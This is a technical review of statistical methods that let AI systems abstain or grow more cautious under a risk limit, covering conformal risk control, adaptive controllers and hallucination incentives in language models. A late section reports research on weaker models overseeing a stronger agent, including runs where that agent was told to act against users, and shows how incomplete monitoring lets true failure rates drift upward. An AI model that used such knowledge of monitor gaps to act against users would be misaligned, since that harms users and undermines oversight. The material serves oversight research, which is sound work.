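If the examples are independent, the number of errors among the 500 answers follows a binomial distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, about 3.4% here, is the highest error rate at which 10 or fewer errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The engineer can therefore certify the threshold for a limit of 4%, but not for a limit of 3%. The 95% confidence means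 that if many engineers repeated the procedure with fresh calibration sets, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 7.5%, which is much looser.

Certification needs a minimum amount of data even if the system makes no errors. At 95% confidence, certifying a limit of 10% requires 29 accepted answers without an error, and certifying a limit of 1% requires 299.

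### Choosing among many thresholds

Engineers usually want the least cautious threshold that meets the risk limit, so they test many. At each threshold, the upper bound on risk has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If 20 such bounds were independent, the chance that at least one was too low would be up to 64%. The real chance is smaller because bounds at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, but searching for a threshold that passes still favours those whose bounds are too low.

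The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each bound needs 99.75% confidence, and the bound for 10 errors in 500 rises from 3.4% to about 4.5%. The threshold that passed a 4% limit when tested alone therefore fails. The correction is easy to leave out. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires it, but their printed algorithm uses the full δ for every threshold.

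Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this into a general method:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each candidate, take the hypothesis that its true risk is above the limit α, and compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis were true.
3. Keep the candidates whose p-values are low enough after a correction for multiple tests.

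With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining threshold has a true risk of at most α, so the engineer can choose the one with the highest coverage without further correction.

Fixed-sequence testing often lets the controller accept more inputs than Bonferroni does. The engineer tests the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from most to least cautious, uses the full δ for each test, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. If the first threshold is very cautious, it may accept too few inputs to pass, and the procedure then stops without certifying any threshold. With 20 accepted answers and no errors, for example, the upper bound on the error rate is still 14%.

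Learn then Test can also set several thresholds together. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 8,000 small photographs to set one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for choosing the set of labels to return. They limited the rejection of familiar images to 5% and the share of label sets that missed the right label to 1%. The system rejected over 99% of images from a different collection. The guarantee covers only familiar images, so the system could accept other kinds of unfamiliar images more often.

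### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past errors to set thresholds with a stated error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to any bounded loss that never increases as the caution parameter λ rises. With n calibration examples and a maximum loss of B per example, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

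(total calibration loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the worst possible loss on the next input. The proof then uses the fact that a new input from the same source as the calibration examples is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples.

For abstention, the loss can be 1 when the system gives a wrong answer and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. With 999 calibration examples and a limit of 2%, the rule allows at most 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02.

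This limits the error rate over all inputs, including those the system declines. If the system answered only 100 of the 999 examples and got 19 wrong, it would meet the 2% limit even though 19% of its answers were wrong. A user who sees only the answers cares about selective risk, which the method does not control directly.

Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise when the system abstains more often, as in the ten-input example. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses a loss that falls by α for each right answer the system gives and rises by 1 − α for each wrong one. At α = 0.1, nine right answers offset one error. The original method can greatly exceed its limit on such a loss. Angelopoulos bounds the excess by how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration example is removed.

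Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact case in which the least cautious threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration data breaks the limit on selective risk. They also show that an excess of 0.5 percentage points in the loss averaged over all inputs can become 5 points in the error rate among answers if the system answers only 10% of inputs. Their remedy starts from a threshold with a certified safety margin and loosens it by a limited amount, so it gains little coverage when the margin is small. Learn then Test avoids the problem because it does not require the risk to fall as caution rises.

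### On average or with high probability

Conformal risk control guarantees that the average risk over possible calibration sets stays below a target, whereas Learn then Test limits the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold with risk above the target. The difference matters because an engineer has only one calibration set. In a test on outlining growths in images of the gut, conformal risk control was set to keep the share of missed pixels below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits were above 10%.

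*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) compared the two kinds of guarantee on 13,859 values that a language model extracted from 800 receipts. Only 49% of the values were right, and the system had to decide which to accept and which to send for review. The limit on selective risk was 10%, and the high-probability guarantees allowed a 10% chance of exceeding that limit. All four rows use the same type of signal.

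| Guarantee | Values accepted | Error rate among accepted | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 21.2% | 9.5% | 14 of 40 |
| High probability, values treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| High probability, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
| High probability, receipts treated as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

Values on the same receipt tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry only about half as much evidence as the same number of independent values. Treating each receipt as one unit avoids this problem, but with only 800 receipts, the method certified nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. Its guarantee covers the average error rate per receipt, not per value.

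A better signal also raised the share of accepted values. When a more flexible model scored the values, the system accepted 31.8% of them under the average guarantee, but it exceeded the limit in 19 of the 40 splits.

### When calibration and deployment data differ

All of these guarantees assume that deployment inputs are like the calibration examples. They usually require exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information, so a new input could just as well have been a calibration example. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. If the required assumption fails, the stated limit is no longer guaranteed, and the threshold alone doesn't show whether it has failed.

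In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold with an error limit of 10% for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on multiple-choice science questions. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Setting the threshold again on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 67% to 36%.

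A threshold can fail to control the error rate when the mix of inputs changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. The error rate went above 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials without the shift. Even 11% is more than the 5% they allowed for, possibly in part because they chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for that number.

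Fitting the signal and the threshold on the same examples can also create a mismatch, because the signal looks better on those examples than it will on new ones. When Gurram did this with the more flexible scoring model, the system accepted 41.6% of values, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 95% of splits.

Recalibration needs more than a few new labels. When Salem and colleagues tested another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, they could certify nothing with 25 labelled examples from a new set of questions. Coverage was 28% with 50 examples and 70% with 500. Some systems instead keep adjusting the threshold after deployment as outcomes arrive.

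### Accuracy gaps between groups

A threshold can meet its overall limit while the system serves some people badly. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five image and text datasets in which a misleading feature often accompanies the correct label. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

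Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

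Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. At threshold t, the system answers only when the margin is at least t or at most −t. For a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, they prove that raising the threshold increases accuracy on the answered inputs if accuracy without abstention is above 50%, and decreases it if that accuracy is below 50%.

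For example, suppose the margins in groups A and B follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for A and −0.25 for B. Without abstention, A's accuracy is 84% and B's is 40%. At a threshold of 1, A's accuracy rises to 96% and B's falls to 32%, because most of B's confident answers are wrong. If B's curve were centred on +0.25 instead, the same threshold would raise B's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but the gap between the groups would still grow from 24 to 27 points.

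Jones and colleagues therefore tried to make the base model's accuracy more equal across groups before adding abstention. They trained it to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This training method requires group labels, which engineers often lack.

### Separate thresholds and other signals

A group-conditional method sets a separate threshold for each group. If every group's error rate stays below 10%, the overall rate does too, whatever the mix of groups. Salem and colleagues tested separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions when the test had more hard questions. The share of trials above the limit fell from 47% to 0% for Qwen3-4B and from 32% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B, whose signal ranked errors poorly, it fell only from 15% to 11%. Separate thresholds do not help if the questions within a group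 change.

The full method arranges groups in a hierarchy, so an input that fails its own group's threshold can still pass a broader group's threshold, and it corrects δ for the number of groups. On the original mix of questions, this reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma-3-4B. The error rate for Qwen3-4B fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% limit, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have allowed. The groups in this test were levels of difficulty, mostly defined by the model's own confidence, so the results do not show how well the method would protect demographic groups.

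Dividing the calibration set into groups leaves less data for each threshold. With five groups and a total δ of 0.05, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers without an error to certify an error limit of 10%, compared with 29 for a single threshold. The benefit of dividing depends on how much the groups differ. Gurram grouped values by how clearly the system could locate them in the document. On the receipts, this raised the share the system could accept with a high-probability guarantee from under 10% to 17.1%, because a single threshold had to be strict enough for the worst values. On a set of scanned forms, where more values were already correct, it lowered the share from 28.0% to 14.9%.

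Another option is to change the confidence measure. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, they first measured confidence as the gap between the two highest class scores. At a target coverage of 80%, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure, depending on the model. Using the highest score alone reduced this difference to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate among answers by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, a set of objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate by about 4 points. It reduced the coverage gap, initially 6 to 10 points, by 2.6 and 4.3 points for two of the models but hardly changed it for the third.

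Adding random noise to a signal also evens out coverage, because it weakens the signal's link to everything about the input, including whether the model gets it wrong. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the new signal with a noisy version of the old one. The new signal was better on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ the noisy signal did at least as well on both coverage and errors for one of the three models.

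## Adjusting caution during deployment

A system that receives feedback on the outcomes of its decisions can adjust its threshold during deployment, becoming more cautious after each failure and slightly less cautious after each success.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, applied this idea to prediction intervals. An ordinary conformal method makes a 90% interval just wide enough to have contained the truth in 90% of past cases, which may be too narrow after a shift. The adaptive method keeps the goal of 90% but varies the share of past cases that the interval must be wide enough to cover. If λ is that share and α is the permitted miss rate, the update after each outcome is

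λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. (Gibbs and Candès write the rule in terms of 1 − λ, which reverses the signs.) With α = 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, a miss raises λ by 0.0045 and a hit lowers it by 0.0005, so λ stays level when there are nine hits for every miss.

When λ is above 1, the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, so λ falls. When λ is below 0, the interval is empty and always misses, so λ rises. This keeps λ bounded, so the miss rate over T steps must end up close to α, whatever the data. If λ starts at 0.9 and η = 0.005, the miss rate differs from α by at most 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

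Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, or how much their prices move from day to day. On four of them, intervals with a fixed λ clearly failed at times. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, they missed the actual volatility far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four stocks, the adaptive intervals' coverage, averaged over two-year windows, differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

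### Adjusting the decision directly

Better prediction intervals do not always lead to better decisions. If a robot crossing a busy square mispredicts where a pedestrian on the far side will walk, adaptive conformal inference widens the predicted regions. The robot may then find no free path, even though that pedestrian was never in its way.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the decision itself. The engineer supplies a family of decision rules, ordered by a caution parameter λ, and a loss between 0 and 1 that the system observes after it acts. The update has the same form:

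λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

Here α is the target for the average loss. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A safe step lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen safe steps cancel one failure. The update requires only the loss from the decision the system took, not the losses other settings would have produced.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested this on recorded pedestrian movements from one crowded scene. λ set how much weight the robot gave to staying away from people relative to reaching its goal. With the three larger step sizes, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner based on adaptive prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size they tried. A planner that ignored pedestrians took 9 seconds and collided, and one with a fixed, very cautious setting never reached the goal.

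In a simulated factory, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt and failed more often as the belt ran faster. The controller slowed the belt after too many failed grasps and otherwise sped it up. The controller kept failures within a 5% limit, which two standard learning algorithms exceeded, and performed as well as a controller that knew the right speed in advance.

### Why the average loss stays near the target

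The proof adds up the updates. Over T steps the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

λ(T+1) − λ(1) = η(total loss − αT)

and therefore

average loss = α + (λ(T+1) − λ(1)) / (ηT)

This equation holds for any sequence of events. The average loss can exceed α only if λ has risen, so if λ has an upper limit, the excess shrinks towards zero as T grows.

To get an upper limit, suppose there is a value λ_safe at and above which the loss is always zero. Then λ can rise only when it is below λ_safe, and one step raises it by at most η. If it starts no higher than λ_safe + η, it never exceeds that value, so

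average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ(1))/η + 1) / T

If α = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ_safe = 2 and λ starts at 0, the bound after T steps is 0.05 + 21/T. This is 26% after 100 steps, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000.

The early excess can occur. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, construct a case with one harmless action and one that always fails but looks better until λ reaches λ_safe. With the numbers above, the first 22 steps all fail. After that, the system repeats a cycle of nineteen safe steps and one failure forever. The controller limits how often the system takes the second action but never identifies it as always harmful.

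Starting at λ_safe reduces the 21 in the bound to 1 but makes the system perform worse at first. The proof does not assume that the data come from a stable source, so it also covers shifts in the data that the controller's own decisions cause.

### When no setting is safe

The bound fails if even the most cautious setting causes too much loss. If a robot's most cautious mode still fails on 10% of steps and the target is 5%, λ rises without limit, by an average of 0.005 per step, and the failure rate stays at 10% or more. Prediction sets always have a safe setting, because a set that contains every possible answer cannot miss, but a car that is already sliding on ice may not have one.

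Lekeufack and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which is that a cautious setting must bring the average loss down to the target or below within K steps. This gives a robot time to brake and adds at most K − 1 to the bound on total loss. Someone who knows the machine still has to establish that such a setting exists, for example by testing an emergency stop. If λ keeps climbing and losses do not fall, there may be no safe setting.

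### When feedback is late or wrong

A controller that never learns about its failures keeps lowering λ, but late feedback is less of a problem. Overman and Bayati prove that if every loss becomes known within D steps, the bound on total loss grows by at most D. A delay of 50 steps could therefore add up to 5 percentage points to the average loss over 1,000 steps, but only 0.05 points over 100,000.

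Random errors in the observed losses matter less over time if they average to zero, but systematic errors persist. If a monitor notices only half of all failures, a controller that holds noticed failures to 5% can let the true rate settle near 10%.

Robots can often get feedback without human labels by comparing their predictions with what they observe a moment later. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car whose learned model of its surroundings was trained without slippery areas. On a slippery area, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. Ensemble disagreement stayed low, but the prediction errors rose. The researchers used adaptive conformal inference to turn these errors into a radius around the predicted state, and judged safety by the worst state within it. With this method, the car avoided an obstacle that it hit when using the other safety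 filters.

Cao and Bansal start with the largest radius, so the car is most cautious when it has little data. They also cap the radius to avoid considering meaningless states. The original proof no longer applies with a cap, and their own guarantee assumes that the new drive is like the calibration drives. If no calibration drive included a slippery road, the guarantee does not cover driving on one.

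### Buying a few labels

When outcomes do not arrive by themselves, the system can pay for some. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, call their method an active risk certificate. It works as follows:

1. Pick n cases at random from a recent window and request their labels.
2. Calculate the error rate in this sample.
3. Add a margin for chance, √(ln(π²n²/6δ_t) / 2n), to get an upper bound on the error rate in the whole window.
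4. If the bound is at or below a threshold τ, keep operating, with cheap corrections where they help. If it is above τ, abstain or hand over, and schedule a return to an earlier model or retraining.

Here δ_t is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong at step t. These chances shrink over time and add up to δ, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample has to be random, because labelling only the cases that look suspicious would distort the estimated error rate.

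"A few labels" can mean hundreds. For τ = 20% and δ = 5%, the formula requires 180 labels without an error at the first step and 371 at the thousandth. A single test at a time fixed in advance would need only 14. The extra labels make the bound hold at every step, however the system decides when to request more.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the method on tissue images that came from one hospital after another, with labels arriving 50 steps late. The method's error rate never exceeded 20%. The same controller without the certificate exceeded that limit 7 times, a model that adapted constantly did so 3 times, and a system that only raised alarms did so 46 times. On a sequence of photographs, sketches and other kinds of pictures, the counts were 1, 11, 6 and 63, in the same order.

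The reported costs are less convincing. Constant adaptation is supposed to add one unit of cost per step, but its total for the hospital images was 58 units, even though recovery from a shift alone took 74 steps. Because of the delay, the certificate also checks a window that ends 50 steps in the past, so it does not cover later changes.

### Clustered failures

A bound on the average failure rate allows failures to come all at once. Suppose 1,000 steps pass without a failure, so λ falls by 5. If conditions then change abruptly, it can take 53 failures in a row to bring λ back to where it was. The failure rate over all 1,053 steps is then 5.0%, so the long-run average is still on target.

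A lower limit on λ prevents this build-up. It does not weaken the upper bound on average loss, because it can only raise λ.

The choice of loss also matters. In the pedestrian test, the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. The planner that ignored pedestrians averaged 4.1 metres and the conformal controller with the smallest step size averaged 3.3 metres, but both collided. A loss that counts every moment spent too close to someone would reflect the danger better.

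A larger step size makes the controller react faster to change, but also makes λ swing more in stable conditions. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of the adaptive method with different step sizes and favour those that have done best recently, so no single step size has to be chosen in advance. This limits errors over shorter periods, though the limit depends on how fast conditions change.

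Gibbs and Candès also discuss an objection from Bastani and colleagues, that a method can hit its average target because too much caution at some times makes up for too little at others. For example, a method that gives an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage, but its intervals are useless. In Gibbs and Candès's experiments, the new method did not behave this way.

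### Severe failures

If the loss is only 0 or 1, the controller reacts to a slight violation exactly as it does to a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". Their controller predicts how far each action will keep the machine from a safety limit, and it allows only actions whose predicted distance is larger than the current error margin. They replace the usual loss with

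loss = miss × (1 + β × cost)

where miss is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin, cost measures the severity of any violation from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity counts. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1 and β = 4, a miss without a violation still raises λ by 0.095. The worst possible violation raises it by 0.495, which takes 99 safe steps to cancel.

In the long run, this loss averages α. A violation can happen only when there is a miss, so violations occur on at most a fraction α of steps, and the average cost is at most α/β. In the example, these limits are 5% and 0.0125. If every violation were of the worst kind, violations could occur on at most 1% of steps. The proof assumes that some allowed action, such as emergency braking, is always available.

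Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated machines that could do their task better by breaking the safety limit. The table shows results for a car that has to climb a hill.

| Rule | α | Steps in violation | Average cost of violations | Task cost, rescaled (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.10 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.10 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |

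The cost-aware rule was much safer than the standard rule at the same α, but the standard rule with a stricter α of 0.01 beat it on all three measures. On this task, the improvement may therefore come from greater caution overall, which an engineer could get by lowering α.

Neither rule suits very rare catastrophes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this about their own method and recommend separate checks on individual actions. Lowering α does not solve the problem, because in the earlier example with λ_safe = 2, the bound allows 21 failures at the start even if α is one in a million.

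### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati use the conformal controller to let weaker AI models restrain a stronger one. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, needs a baseline action a₀ that is assumed to be harmless, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The main agent gives each possible action a a utility U(a), and several overseers give it scores q_i(a). The penalty for departing from the baseline is

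Δ(a) = Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

and the system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a).

Suppose the agent gives an action a utility of 8 and the baseline 5. Two overseers score the action 3 and 7, and the baseline 9 and 8. The penalty is the sum of the differences, 6 + 1 = 7, so the system chooses the baseline once λ reaches 3/7, or about 0.43. If the differences added up to only 0.1, λ would have to reach 30. If each overseer gave the action and the baseline the same score, no value of λ would be enough, so the proof assumes that every alternative to the baseline has a penalty above zero.

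The penalty counts differences in either direction, so it also penalises actions that the overseers prefer to the baseline. As a result, overseers do not have to agree on what is good, but the system may reject harmless improvements.

After each action, the system observes the loss and updates λ by the usual rule. Overman and Bayati compared this with a fixed λ in a simulated grid where an agent could harm wildlife on its way to a goal. Animals were common in summer and rare in winter. In sample runs, the adaptive agent did less harm than the fixed one in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it moved more. In longer tests, both agents harmed animals on about 23% of steps, but the adaptive agent earned a higher reward (70 against 62).

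The larger test used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each of the two games had ten runs of 100 steps, starting at λ = 0 with η = 0.1.

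| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates were close to the targets or below them. Overman and Bayati attribute the small excess at α = 0.05 to the short runs. With 100 steps and η = 0.1, each net rise of 0.1 in λ over the run adds one percentage point to the average loss. The effect of oversight on reward depended on the game. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent earned about as much at α = 0.15 as without oversight. In *Pendragon Rising*, it earned 24% less at α = 0.10 than without oversight.

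The test was easier than real oversight in that the system had a violation count for every available action before it acted, and could have ruled out the worst actions directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also played the games, labelled the violations, and the system used those labels both to choose the baseline and to update λ. The results show that the controller can hold a measured violation rate near a target, but not that the overseers could find unlabelled violations. The measured rate also stayed close to its target in a separate experiment on software repair, where the researchers had sometimes instructed the stronger agent to act against the user's interests.

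## Abstention in language models

A system built on a language model can abstain in two ways. In trained abstention, developers teach the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it would probably get wrong. In thresholded abstention, the model always writes an answer, and a separate controller withholds it if a risk signal, such as semantic entropy or the output of a probe, is too high. Both designs have to overcome the model's tendency to guess, which ordinary training and testing encourage.

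### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that matches the statistics of its training text will produce falsehoods even if all of that text is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. If this classifier can't separate true statements from false ones, the model will sometimes write false ones. Apart from some small terms, the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's.

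Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. That share is a standard estimate of how often a new question will be about a fact missing from the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

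Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Without a penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an abstention earns 0. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, a guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of L points and a probability p of being right, a guess earns

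p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to existing benchmarks and stating them in each question. Later, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the scoring rule affects whether a safeguard looks worthwhile. They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

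| Model | Right answers, without → with check | Wrong answers, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

With a penalty of 1 point per error, the check improves the scores of all four models, although a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for each of them. For example, Grok 4's average rises from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

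### Objections to the incentive argument

Some researchers argue that hallucination is unavoidable however models are scored. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 paper, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does simple arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". The two positions are compatible, since such a program avoids false statements without knowing every answer.

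A stronger objection is that benchmarks are only one source of overconfidence. Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the reward models used in this training therefore score such answers higher too. A developer could change how every benchmark is scored and still train its models to sound confident.

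The calculation assumes that a model can tell how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues also told the four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error. The models abstained more often as this reward rose. But without the consistency check, all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Stating the reward did not correct their estimates of their own accuracy.

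Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that does well when the prompt states the scoring rule may still misjudge how much an error would matter to someone asking about a medicine.

### Trained and thresholded abstention at equal coverage

A model that abstains more often usually gives fewer wrong answers, even if it is bad at choosing which questions to skip. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a cautious model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and a bolder one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The cautious model answers 0.05% of all questions incorrectly, and the bolder one 8%. But the bolder model also answers 72% correctly, compared with about 5% for the cautious one, and it might be just as reliable if it answered only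 the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

A fair comparison measures selective risk at the same coverage. A model trained to abstain has only one coverage level, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the threshold of the other design until it answered the same share of questions.

At equal coverage, a method can reduce errors by answering more questions correctly or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and a controller withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong. The remaining 700 answers include 160 errors, a selective risk of 22.9%. If a trained model withholds answers to the same 300 questions but corrects 35 of the remaining errors, its risk falls to 17.9%, even though it is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

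Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared thresholding with three methods that train a model to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that mark questions beyond its knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for abstaining. UCPO is similar but adjusts its rewards during training.

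When the controller used token probabilities as its signal, 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong. With semantic entropy, 85% were wrong, about the same as the 84% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk because its training had also improved its answers. That improvement alone lowered the risk by about 5 percentage points on average.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the thresholded design the same advantage. They trained each model only to answer correctly, fitted a probe to the trained model, and withheld the answers that the probe rated least reliable. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The TruthRL figures are also averaged over three settings of the abstention reward.

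| Trained method | Coverage | Risk of trained method | Risk of original model with probe | Risk of accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The lead of 1.5 points over TruthRL comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was better by an average of 0.3 points. The results show that a separate controller can match the best of these training methods, but not that it is generally better. All three models are small and the questions have short answers, so the results may differ for long answers or for models that carry out tasks.

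A threshold's clearer advantage is that engineers can move it after training and can certify it on labelled examples, as Dong and Shinnou do. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining, coverage hardly changed. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a model that maximised its expected reward would answer when its chance of being right was above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, but average coverage was 55.4%, 55.8% and 55.4%. For Llama on PopQA, coverage even rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased.

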